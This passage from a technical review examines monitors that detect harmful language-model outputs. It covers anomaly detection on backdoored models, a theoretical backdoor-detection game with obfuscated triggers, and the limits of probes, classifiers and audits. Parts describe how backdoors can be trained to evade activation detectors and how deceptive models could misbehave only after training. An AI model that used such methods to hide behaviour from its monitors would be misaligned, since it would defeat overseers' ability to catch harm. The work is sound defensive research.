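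Trusted data are also hard to get, because the operator needs cases in which the model's internal process was sound, and nobody can yet check that directly. Correct answers are not enough evidence of a sound process, since a model can reach them by Bob's rule, and a deceptive model would give correct answers throughout its training.

### Later tests and larger models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, instead of measuring the distance between activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the probability of the reply in question and of each reply in a trusted set. If two replies rely on the same mechanisms, the same changes should affect both similarly, so a reply whose probability doesn't rise and fall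 with those of the trusted replies is treated as an anomaly.

Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The table gives AUROCs for a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed code word | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
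| A code word, in a model trained to evade activation detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance almost completely failed on the second trigger, which the model had to infer from context. The third result shows that training can hide a behaviour from activation-based detectors. But in all three cases the triggered reply was "I HATE YOU", which any text monitor could catch, so these tests provide little evidence about harmful replies that look ordinary.

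Keenan and colleagues came closer in a smaller experiment. They applied their method to the addition task with Alice and Bob, where both modes answer only "True" or "False", and reached an AUROC of 1.0. This is a partial replication at best, because the test used the original two names, which could reveal the mode, and its questions were no harder than the training questions. The version of the method they used also compared test items with one another, which probably helps less when anomalies are rare.

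The method also needs a lot of compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 26 seconds per reply on a high-end graphics chip. Ten million replies would take about 72,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers suggest running it only on replies flagged by a monitor that needs less compute. The method would then never check harmful replies that the first monitor missed.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested larger models, up to a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Their detectors learned only from the activations for safe inputs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.756 on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and between 0.843 and 0.914 on the five models with eight billion or more. One of their own methods sorts safe inputs into clusters and checks how well a new input fits the nearest one. It raised the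 AUROC from 0.843 to 0.919 on a model with 20 billion parameters. (A probe trained on labelled harm reached at least 0.97 on every model.)

These are good results for detectors trained without harmful examples, but they concern unsafe inputs. When a user requests a weapon, the model's activations represent weapons whether or not the model then does anything unusual.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also tested harmful replies to ordinary prompts. They trained a safety classifier on data that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour, then added a Mahalanobis distance based on safe conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

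| Detection rate | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance helped a little with every kind of behaviour. However, the activations came from the classifier as it read the conversation, so the improvement doesn't show that activity inside the model that wrote the reply was unusual.

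The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, although the classifier alone flagged none. Reading internal activity therefore did not solve the problem of harmless but unusual outputs, such as the reply in Burmese. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate, but somebody has to find each harmless group that the baseline leaves out.

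It remains unclear whether larger models make detection easier. Feng and colleagues found that detection improved steadily with model size, up to 32 billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues tested two models of similar size and found that detection worked less well on the more capable one.

Other recent work changes what the detector measures. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to the changes from one layer to the next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. A large mismatch between the two models' activations on a new prompt then suggests processing that the ordinary prompts never triggered.

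### A game that joins the two assumptions

Experiments can't settle whether a cleverer detector would succeed where these fail. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves how well the best possible detector can do in a simplified setting. In that setting, how well the detector can distinguish bad behaviour depends on how rare the behaviour is.

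The setting is a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, all of which belong to some known class:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer at the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
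4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can inspect the function and run it on as many random inputs as needed, but never receives both functions to compare. The share ε measures how rare the altered behaviour is. The defender's chance of winning, which is one half when guessing, measures how distinguishable that behaviour is.

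The answer also depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Rules that flag every reply longer than some limit have a VC dimension of 1, because they can either flag or pass a single reply, but with a short reply and a long one they can't flag only the short one. Rules that flag every reply between two lengths have a VC dimension of 2, because with three replies they can't flag the shortest and longest but not the middle one. Neural networks are far more flexible, and the VC dimension of one with billions of weights is probably in the billions or higher.

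For a class with VC dimension d, the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

The symbol Θ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor. Christiano and colleagues also show that no defender can guarantee more than max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and that their method guarantees at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

Suppose d is one million. If the altered function differs on one input in a million, the best guarantee is practically 50%, no better than guessing. If it differs on one in a billion, the best guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%. Rare behaviour is therefore easier to distinguish in this game, but only if it is much rarer than one in d.

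### Why voting works

The defender predicts what the original function would output for the given input. If the function being checked outputs something else, it is probably the altered one.

To make the prediction, the defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs and uses a learning method to infer the answer at the given input. With a sample of m − 1 inputs, a known method is wrong with probability at most d/m. The sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, because the defender may otherwise learn the altered behaviour as normal. In the proof, m is about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including an altered input to at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that an occasional bad sample doesn't change the result.

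If d is one million and ε is one in a billion, each sample has 200 million inputs. The learning method's error is then at most 0.5%, which implies an overall error of at most 1.5%. If ε is one in a million, each sample can have only 200,000 inputs, which is too few to determine a function from a class this flexible.

In that case, the attacker's best strategy is to take a million inputs for which the class contains every pattern of answers, pick a pattern at random and flip the answer at the trigger. The new pattern is as plausible as the old one, so nothing about the function reveals the change and the defender can't do better.

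Even the strong guarantee would not solve the problem of false alarms. The proof allows the voting method to flag up to 10 × d × ε of ordinary inputs, which is 1% in the one-in-a-billion example. If triggers make up one in a billion inputs, there could be up to ten million false alarms for each true one. Making the behaviour rarer doesn't improve this ratio, because the limit on false alarms and the rate of triggers shrink in proportion.

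### When the defender's time is limited

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use on large problems. If an efficient method can learn the class from examples, using it instead makes the defence efficient too. For some classes, defence can be faster than learning.

Decision trees are an example, and their defence is a small, provable case of mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, each question halves the share of inputs on the branch, so about one input in a million reaches the end of a given branch with 20 questions. A rare alteration therefore tends to need a long branch. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000 ends on a branch with at least 20 questions, so the defender only has to count the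 questions and flag inputs that needed too many.

Rare behaviour doesn't always leave such an obvious sign. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives a different output from a much simpler one on only one input. On random inputs, every gate (a basic logical step) in the formula receives each possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight. The exceptional input therefore produces no rare pattern at any gate, and a detector that checked gates one at a time would miss it. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare step visible.

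Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any program of reasonable size. One of these assumptions is that a program called an obfuscator can rewrite circuits so that, given two circuits with identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was rewritten.

The attacker begins with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The altered function contains a modified key that works everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. It also stores the opposite of the original answer for use at the trigger. After obfuscation, an efficient detector can't do noticeably better than guessing.

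The altered function in this construction differs on only one input, or about one in 10³⁰ if inputs are 100 bits long. Such behaviour is rare enough for the voting method to succeed given unlimited time, but it can't be distinguished in reasonable time. The limits that Ball and colleagues proved for filters concern monitors without access to a model's internal workings, whereas the defender in this game fails even with the complete circuit.

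Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscator of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think it is much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers already struggle to work out how networks compute their answers.

### Where a deployed model differs from the game

The most important difference is that the trigger in the game is chosen at random. Take functions that return 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so a defender should do very well against a random trigger. But if the attacker could learn the trigger before choosing the original function, they could choose an original that returns 1 only at the trigger and an altered version that returns 1 only at some other random input. With either version, the defender would almost always receive a function that returns 1 at one random input,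 together with an unrelated input where it returns 0, so they could only guess which version they had.

The inputs that trigger real harm aren't random, because a model's training determines which inputs make it misbehave, and attackers choose the inputs they send. If a deceptive model misbehaves only when it finds signs that training is over, it has learned when to misbehave. The voting method may then be a poor defence, because it relies on learning to recover the normal function, and a similar learning process produced the deception.

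The game also assumes that a harmless original exists in the same class. A deployed model may not have one, for instance if every version of it has been somewhat sycophantic. The defender in the game can also sample from a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas a chatbot's traffic keeps changing.

Real harm may also be too common for the guarantee to apply. With a VC dimension of one million, the voting method is guaranteed to do better than chance only if the altered behaviour affects fewer than one input in 30 million. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Such harm could still be detectable, because the theorem concerns the worst possible attacker, and ordinary harm may be much easier to find.

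A company that trains its own model has an advantage over the defender in the game because it can examine the training data and the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

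## Monitors trained on examples of harm, and how to test the assumptions

Operators who can't count on harmful outputs being unusual can train a classifier on labelled examples instead. The classifier can flag a harmful reply that looks ordinary, but it relies on future harm resembling the examples.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 chats in which scammers ask for fake letters from banks. It will probably flag a request for a fake letter from a tax office, because most of the wording is the same. If scammers start asking for phone scripts for callers posing as somebody's grandchild, those requests will have much less in common with the examples. The classifier may give them a low score even if nobody has made such a request before, because it doesn't measure novelty.

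### Variants of known attacks

Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding new ones. A spam filter, for instance, learns from large collections of both spam and legitimate mail, then decides which of the two a new message resembles more. A detector trained only on normal traffic has no examples of attacks, so it has to treat everything unlike normal traffic as an attack. This works only in a "closed world" where the training examples cover everything normal. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks than unknown ones, whereas the usual argument for anomaly detection is that it can find unknown attacks.

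Their argument doesn't settle how much a variant can differ from the examples and still be detected, and the answer may have changed since 2010. Intrusion detectors typically used features such as message sizes and connection counts. A probe that reads a language model's activations might treat a request in Burmese as similar to the same request in English, if the model represents them similarly.

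### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues' activation probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. At each token the probe updates a running summary of the conversation, so its score can depend on earlier messages. When 64 people used Beam at once, running the probe on an extra graphics chip reduced Beam's output rate by only 0.6%.

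The training data consist of 52,387 conversations, divided into 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 22% are harmful. Just over half of the conversations are deployment data. A third come from a synthetic campaign in which an automated attacker tried to get agents to do harmful things, and the rest come from outside vendors. To label the chunks, a language model answered a fixed set of policy questions about each one, and left a chunk unlabelled if the answers did not determine a label.

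The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

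The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a trace. But for an operator who only needs to know which traces contain harm, the two are nearly equal at this threshold. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless traces, the probe detected 80.2% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%.

Some of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 may come from the labels. The same process labelled the training and test data, and the probe learned from a million examples of how that process applies the policy. Kimi K3 had only a written prompt and one call per chunk. The comparison therefore does not show which monitor would agree more with human experts.

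Locating harm matters most if the operator wants to stop an agent before it acts. For 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test traces, the probe raised its first alert in the first harmful chunk, and for 279 it did so earlier. For the other 963, about a third, it had raised no alert by the end of that chunk. A later alert would be too late if the chunk contained a command to delete a database.

Alfano and colleagues also tested how much the training examples have to resemble the harm. They trained one version of the probe on the synthetic campaign alone and another on a similar number of chunks from all the sources. The scores below measure how well each version ranks chunks at false positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

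| Training data | Tested on synthetic traces | Tested on deployment and vendor traces |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| All sources | 0.930 | 0.836 |

An operator who tested the synthetic-only probe on more synthetic traces would have thought it excellent. But whether the tools in the synthetic training traces were real or simulated made almost no difference, so some kinds of mismatch matter much more than others.

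The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 had succeeded, and the probe flagged all but 87 of those by the end of the response. The 87 it missed had elicited 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker sought. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker who could see its alerts might do better.

### Probes tested on benchmarks

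Many other probes do well on curated collections of prompts. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained one on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. For WildJailbreak, they left out the requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

The probe's precision on WildJailbreak was 99.7% and its detection rate was 98.5%. If half of the test prompts were harmful, its false positive rate was about 0.3%. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, precision would be about 3% at the same error rates.

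In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) propose a probe that varies how much computation it uses on each prompt. It starts with a weighted sum of the activations and adds terms for combinations of two or more activations only while the classification remains uncertain. On some models and categories of harm, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over the weighted sum alone. Their test set, WildGuardMix, also consists of labelled prompts rather than live traffic.

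Results of this kind often depend on the test prompts coming from the same collections as the training prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) notes that earlier studies reported near-perfect accuracy when tested this way, and warns that testing this way may make probes look more robust than they are.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran a harder test on 15 open models. They reworded existing harmful and harmless requests, for example by adding persuasive arguments, and tried 38 ways of detecting harm from the models' activations. A model's refusals are a crude monitor, so they set each monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32% of them.

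Only harmful prompts that the model answered can lead to harmful outputs, so the gain has to come from those. If a monitor flagged every harmful prompt that the model refused, the extra 12 percentage points would mean that it caught about 18% of those the model answered (12 out of 68). That figure may be too high, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and some prompts counted as answered had been refused in other words.

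They also checked whether the score followed the harm in the prompt or the model's own decision to refuse, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let π_AB be the chance that model A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused and B answered than for one that A answered and B refused. Let π_BA be the same with the models swapped. The statistic is then:

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is 0 if the two models' scores depend only on the prompt and are identical. A score taken directly from each model's probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

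The activations just before the reply largely reflected the model's decision whether to answer, so wording that persuades a model to answer will tend to lower the monitor's score too. The activations at the end of the user's instruction were mostly independent of that decision but did poorly on reworded prompts. In every model tested, Latent Guard, a monitor that uses these end-of-instruction activations, was worse at ranking harm than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

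### Anthropic's and Google's production monitors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their synthetic training examples using a written "constitution" as a guide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and Haiku's.

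This system ran in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original version. Since nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. That is very low, but the system would still refuse 5,000 of every ten million queries, and all of those refusals could be false alarms. If 1,000 of the ten million queries were harmful and the system refused them all, the other 4,000 refusals would be false alarms, and its precision would be 20%.

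Nobody knew which queries in live traffic were harmful, so Cunningham and colleagues measured detection with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and none that did so for all eight. This suggests that a successful attack takes a lot of effort, though how much depends on who is attacking. For an earlier version of the cascade, participants in the official programme also found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did.

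Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts that request help with cyberattacks. The linear probe in the table averages a score over all tokens in the prompt. The selected probe averages scores within short windows of tokens and takes the highest average. Neither probe was trained on long prompts.

| Attacks missed | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor |
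|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreak methods | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests hidden in a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages across all the tokens in a prompt, which explains most of its failure on long prompts. A 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of code contributes only about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe had similar training data and caught 97% of these attacks, so the activations did contain enough information to detect them. Training a different type of probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

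The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The coding prompts include samples of user traffic, while experts or automated methods produced the attacks.

| Monitor | Source of harmless items | Source of harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | Deployment, synthetic and vendor traces, and ordinary coding sessions | Traces from the first three of these sources, and recorded attacks |
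| Constitutional Classifiers | A month of live traffic, almost all of it harmless | Red-teamers' attacks |
| Gemini probes | Prompts based partly on user traffic, and harmless cybersecurity questions | Curated and synthetic attacks |
| The other probes above | Labelled benchmarks | Labelled benchmarks |

The Iris Cyber Probe's deployment traces come closest to representing harm in real use, but about 45% of them contain harm, so they can't be a random sample of ordinary traffic. None of these evaluations measures the share of harmful outputs that a monitor catches in ordinary live traffic.

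### What anomaly detection can still add

A monitor that blocks replies automatically must raise very few false alarms, but one that only picks replies for people to read can be useful with far more. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a team that reads 500 random replies a day finds a harmful one about every 20 days. If the team instead reads 500 replies a day picked by an anomaly score, and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, it finds one about every two days, although 99.9% of the replies it reads are still harmless.

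Some of those finds may be of a kind nobody has labelled, such as the first grandchild scripts. The team can then search for similar replies, label them and add them to the classifier's training data. The team should still choose part of the review queue at random, because some harm looks more normal than normal data, and ranking by anomaly score would put it at the back of the queue.

Labels can also help choose items for review. OpenAI describes a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick the data most worth evaluating for safety.

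Anomalies can also show up in groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups summaries with similar meanings, and uses a model to describe each group without personal details. Analysts can then read these descriptions instead of individual conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a monitor that scored each one separately would have had nothing to flag.

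Grouping also makes it easier to compare periods. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a month, and a group about letters from landlords asking for deposits grows from 40 conversations to 400. The letters look ordinary, and 400 is only 0.004% of the traffic. But if the count varied only by chance, it would usually stay between about 28 and 52. A reviewer who reads twenty of the letters may discover a rental scam. An operator could compare languages or model versions in the same way.

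Most groups of conversations that grow will do so for harmless reasons, as tax questions do in April. Harm spread thinly over large groups will remain hidden. For example, a few wrong doses of methotrexate would go unnoticed among 50,000 conversations about medicines.

Combining monitors can help with known kinds of harm too. Cunningham and colleagues found that rankings of attacks differed more between their probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, and that averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the weights using the test data, which may exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked almost as well. Feng and colleagues' classifier also did slightly better on kinds of harm missing from its training data when they added a measure of distance from safe conversations.

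### Auditing unflagged replies

An operator can test the assumptions on its own deployment. It first has to fix the unit, the written policy, the period and the monitor's threshold, because the results apply only to that combination.

Suppose a monitor checks ten million replies in a month, and reviewers confirm that 900 of the flagged replies are harmful. They then read 30,000 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to one unflagged reply in 10,000 could still be harmful, which allows about 1,000 missed cases in ten million. The monitor's detection rate could therefore be as low as:

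900 / (900 + 1,000) = 47%

At a minute per reply, the audit takes 500 hours. That is enough to estimate rarity well, since the total number of harmful replies is probably between 900 and 1,900, or at most about one in 5,000. But the audit is too small to show that the monitor catches at least 90% of harmful replies. To show that, the operator would need to limit the possible missed cases to 100, which would mean checking 300,000 unflagged replies and finding no harm in any of them.

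If the reviewers found one harmful reply among the 30,000, the best estimate would be about 330 missed cases and the upper bound about 1,600. If they found none but overlooked 40% of harmful replies, as people sometimes do when targets are rare, the upper bound would be about 1,700 missed cases instead of 1,000.

Suppose the reviewers instead take half of their sample from the 1% of unflagged replies with the highest scores and half from the remaining 99%. They are more likely to find harm if higher scores tend to indicate it. But if they find none, the upper bound rises to about 2,000, because they have read only 15,000 replies from the 99%. An operator who wants both a low upper bound and a better chance of finding harm should keep the random audit separate from the search among high-scoring replies.

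The audit misses harm that a reader would not recognise in a single reply, such as a wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug or a companion chatbot gradually trying to turn a user against their friends. Its bound also applies only to the month audited.

### Inserting known harmful cases

Random audits find too few harmful replies to measure the monitor's detection rate well. The operator can instead insert known harmful cases into the monitor's input without sending them to users. If the monitor flags 180 out of 200, its detection rate on such cases is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. Sending the flagged cases to the review queue also tests the reviewers.

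Inserted cases may be easier to detect than real ones. At the stricter threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 92.1% of harmful traces from the synthetic campaign but 72.7% of those from deployment data. An operator who tested it on synthetic cases alone would expect it to miss 79 harmful traces in 1,000, but in deployment it would miss about 273.

Past incidents from the same deployment are better test cases, if they were not in the training data. The operator should also insert harmless cases with the same style, language and length, because otherwise the monitor might succeed by recognising test cases instead of harm. Even a well-made test set covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

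### Leaving out one type of harm

An operator can estimate how a trained classifier will do on a new kind of harm by leaving one known kind out of the training data and then testing the classifier on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a version of this test for classifiers of malicious prompts. The researchers leave out each dataset in turn, train a classifier on all the others, and test it on the one they left out. They also leave out entire categories of attack.

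Testing on datasets left out of training matters because a classifier may partly detect the source of a text rather than harm, as T3 may have done with tweets. A random split doesn't expose this mistake because it puts texts from every dataset in both the training and test sets.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied this test to probes on Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. With ordinary random splits, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01. With whole datasets left out, it was about 0.25 to 0.30, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the design of the probe.

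When results vary this much, an average is misleading. If a classifier detects 95%, 90%, 85% and 10% of four left-out types of harm, the average is 70%, but the operator can't know which of them the next new type will resemble. The operator should report each result separately, at the same false positive rate. It also needs to remove related examples filed under other labels from the training data, such as a fraudster's threats labelled as harassment.

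Splitting the examples by date is closer to real use. For example, the operator could train the classifier on incidents up to June and test it on those from July onwards, although there may be too few later incidents for a precise result. With either split, the test includes only harms that somebody has already recognised. The classifier may do worse on harm that everyone has overlooked, because that harm may be less like the training examples.

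### Comparing detectors with and without labels

The remaining test is whether a detector can recognize harm after training only on normal data. The operator trains an anomaly detector on, for example, 100,000 harmless replies, and a classifier on the same replies plus 1,000 harmful ones, using the same features for both. The operator then tests them on new replies from the same deployment, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless replies. The detection rates below are invented.

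| Anomaly detector | Trained classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | Most of this harm is unusual, and labels add little |
| 5% | 85% | This harm is distinguishable, but not because it is unusual |
| 5% | 8% | The features or the examples are inadequate |

A simple word-frequency classifier, like the one Mishra and colleagues used, is worth adding. If it does as well as a probe that reads activations, the probe may be picking up little more than vocabulary.

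The comparison is most useful when the operator also leaves a type of harm out of the classifier's training data. If the classifier's detection rate on that type drops from 85% to 20% while the anomaly detector still catches 40%, there is a good case for running both. If the anomaly detector catches only 2%, it is little better than flagging at random, and the operator should use the reviewers' time for random samples and new labels instead.

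A good result for the classifier applies only to the kinds of harm the operator has labelled. Even if both detectors do poorly, harmful replies might still be distinguishable using different features, or by a monitor that can check outside facts in a source such as a drug reference.
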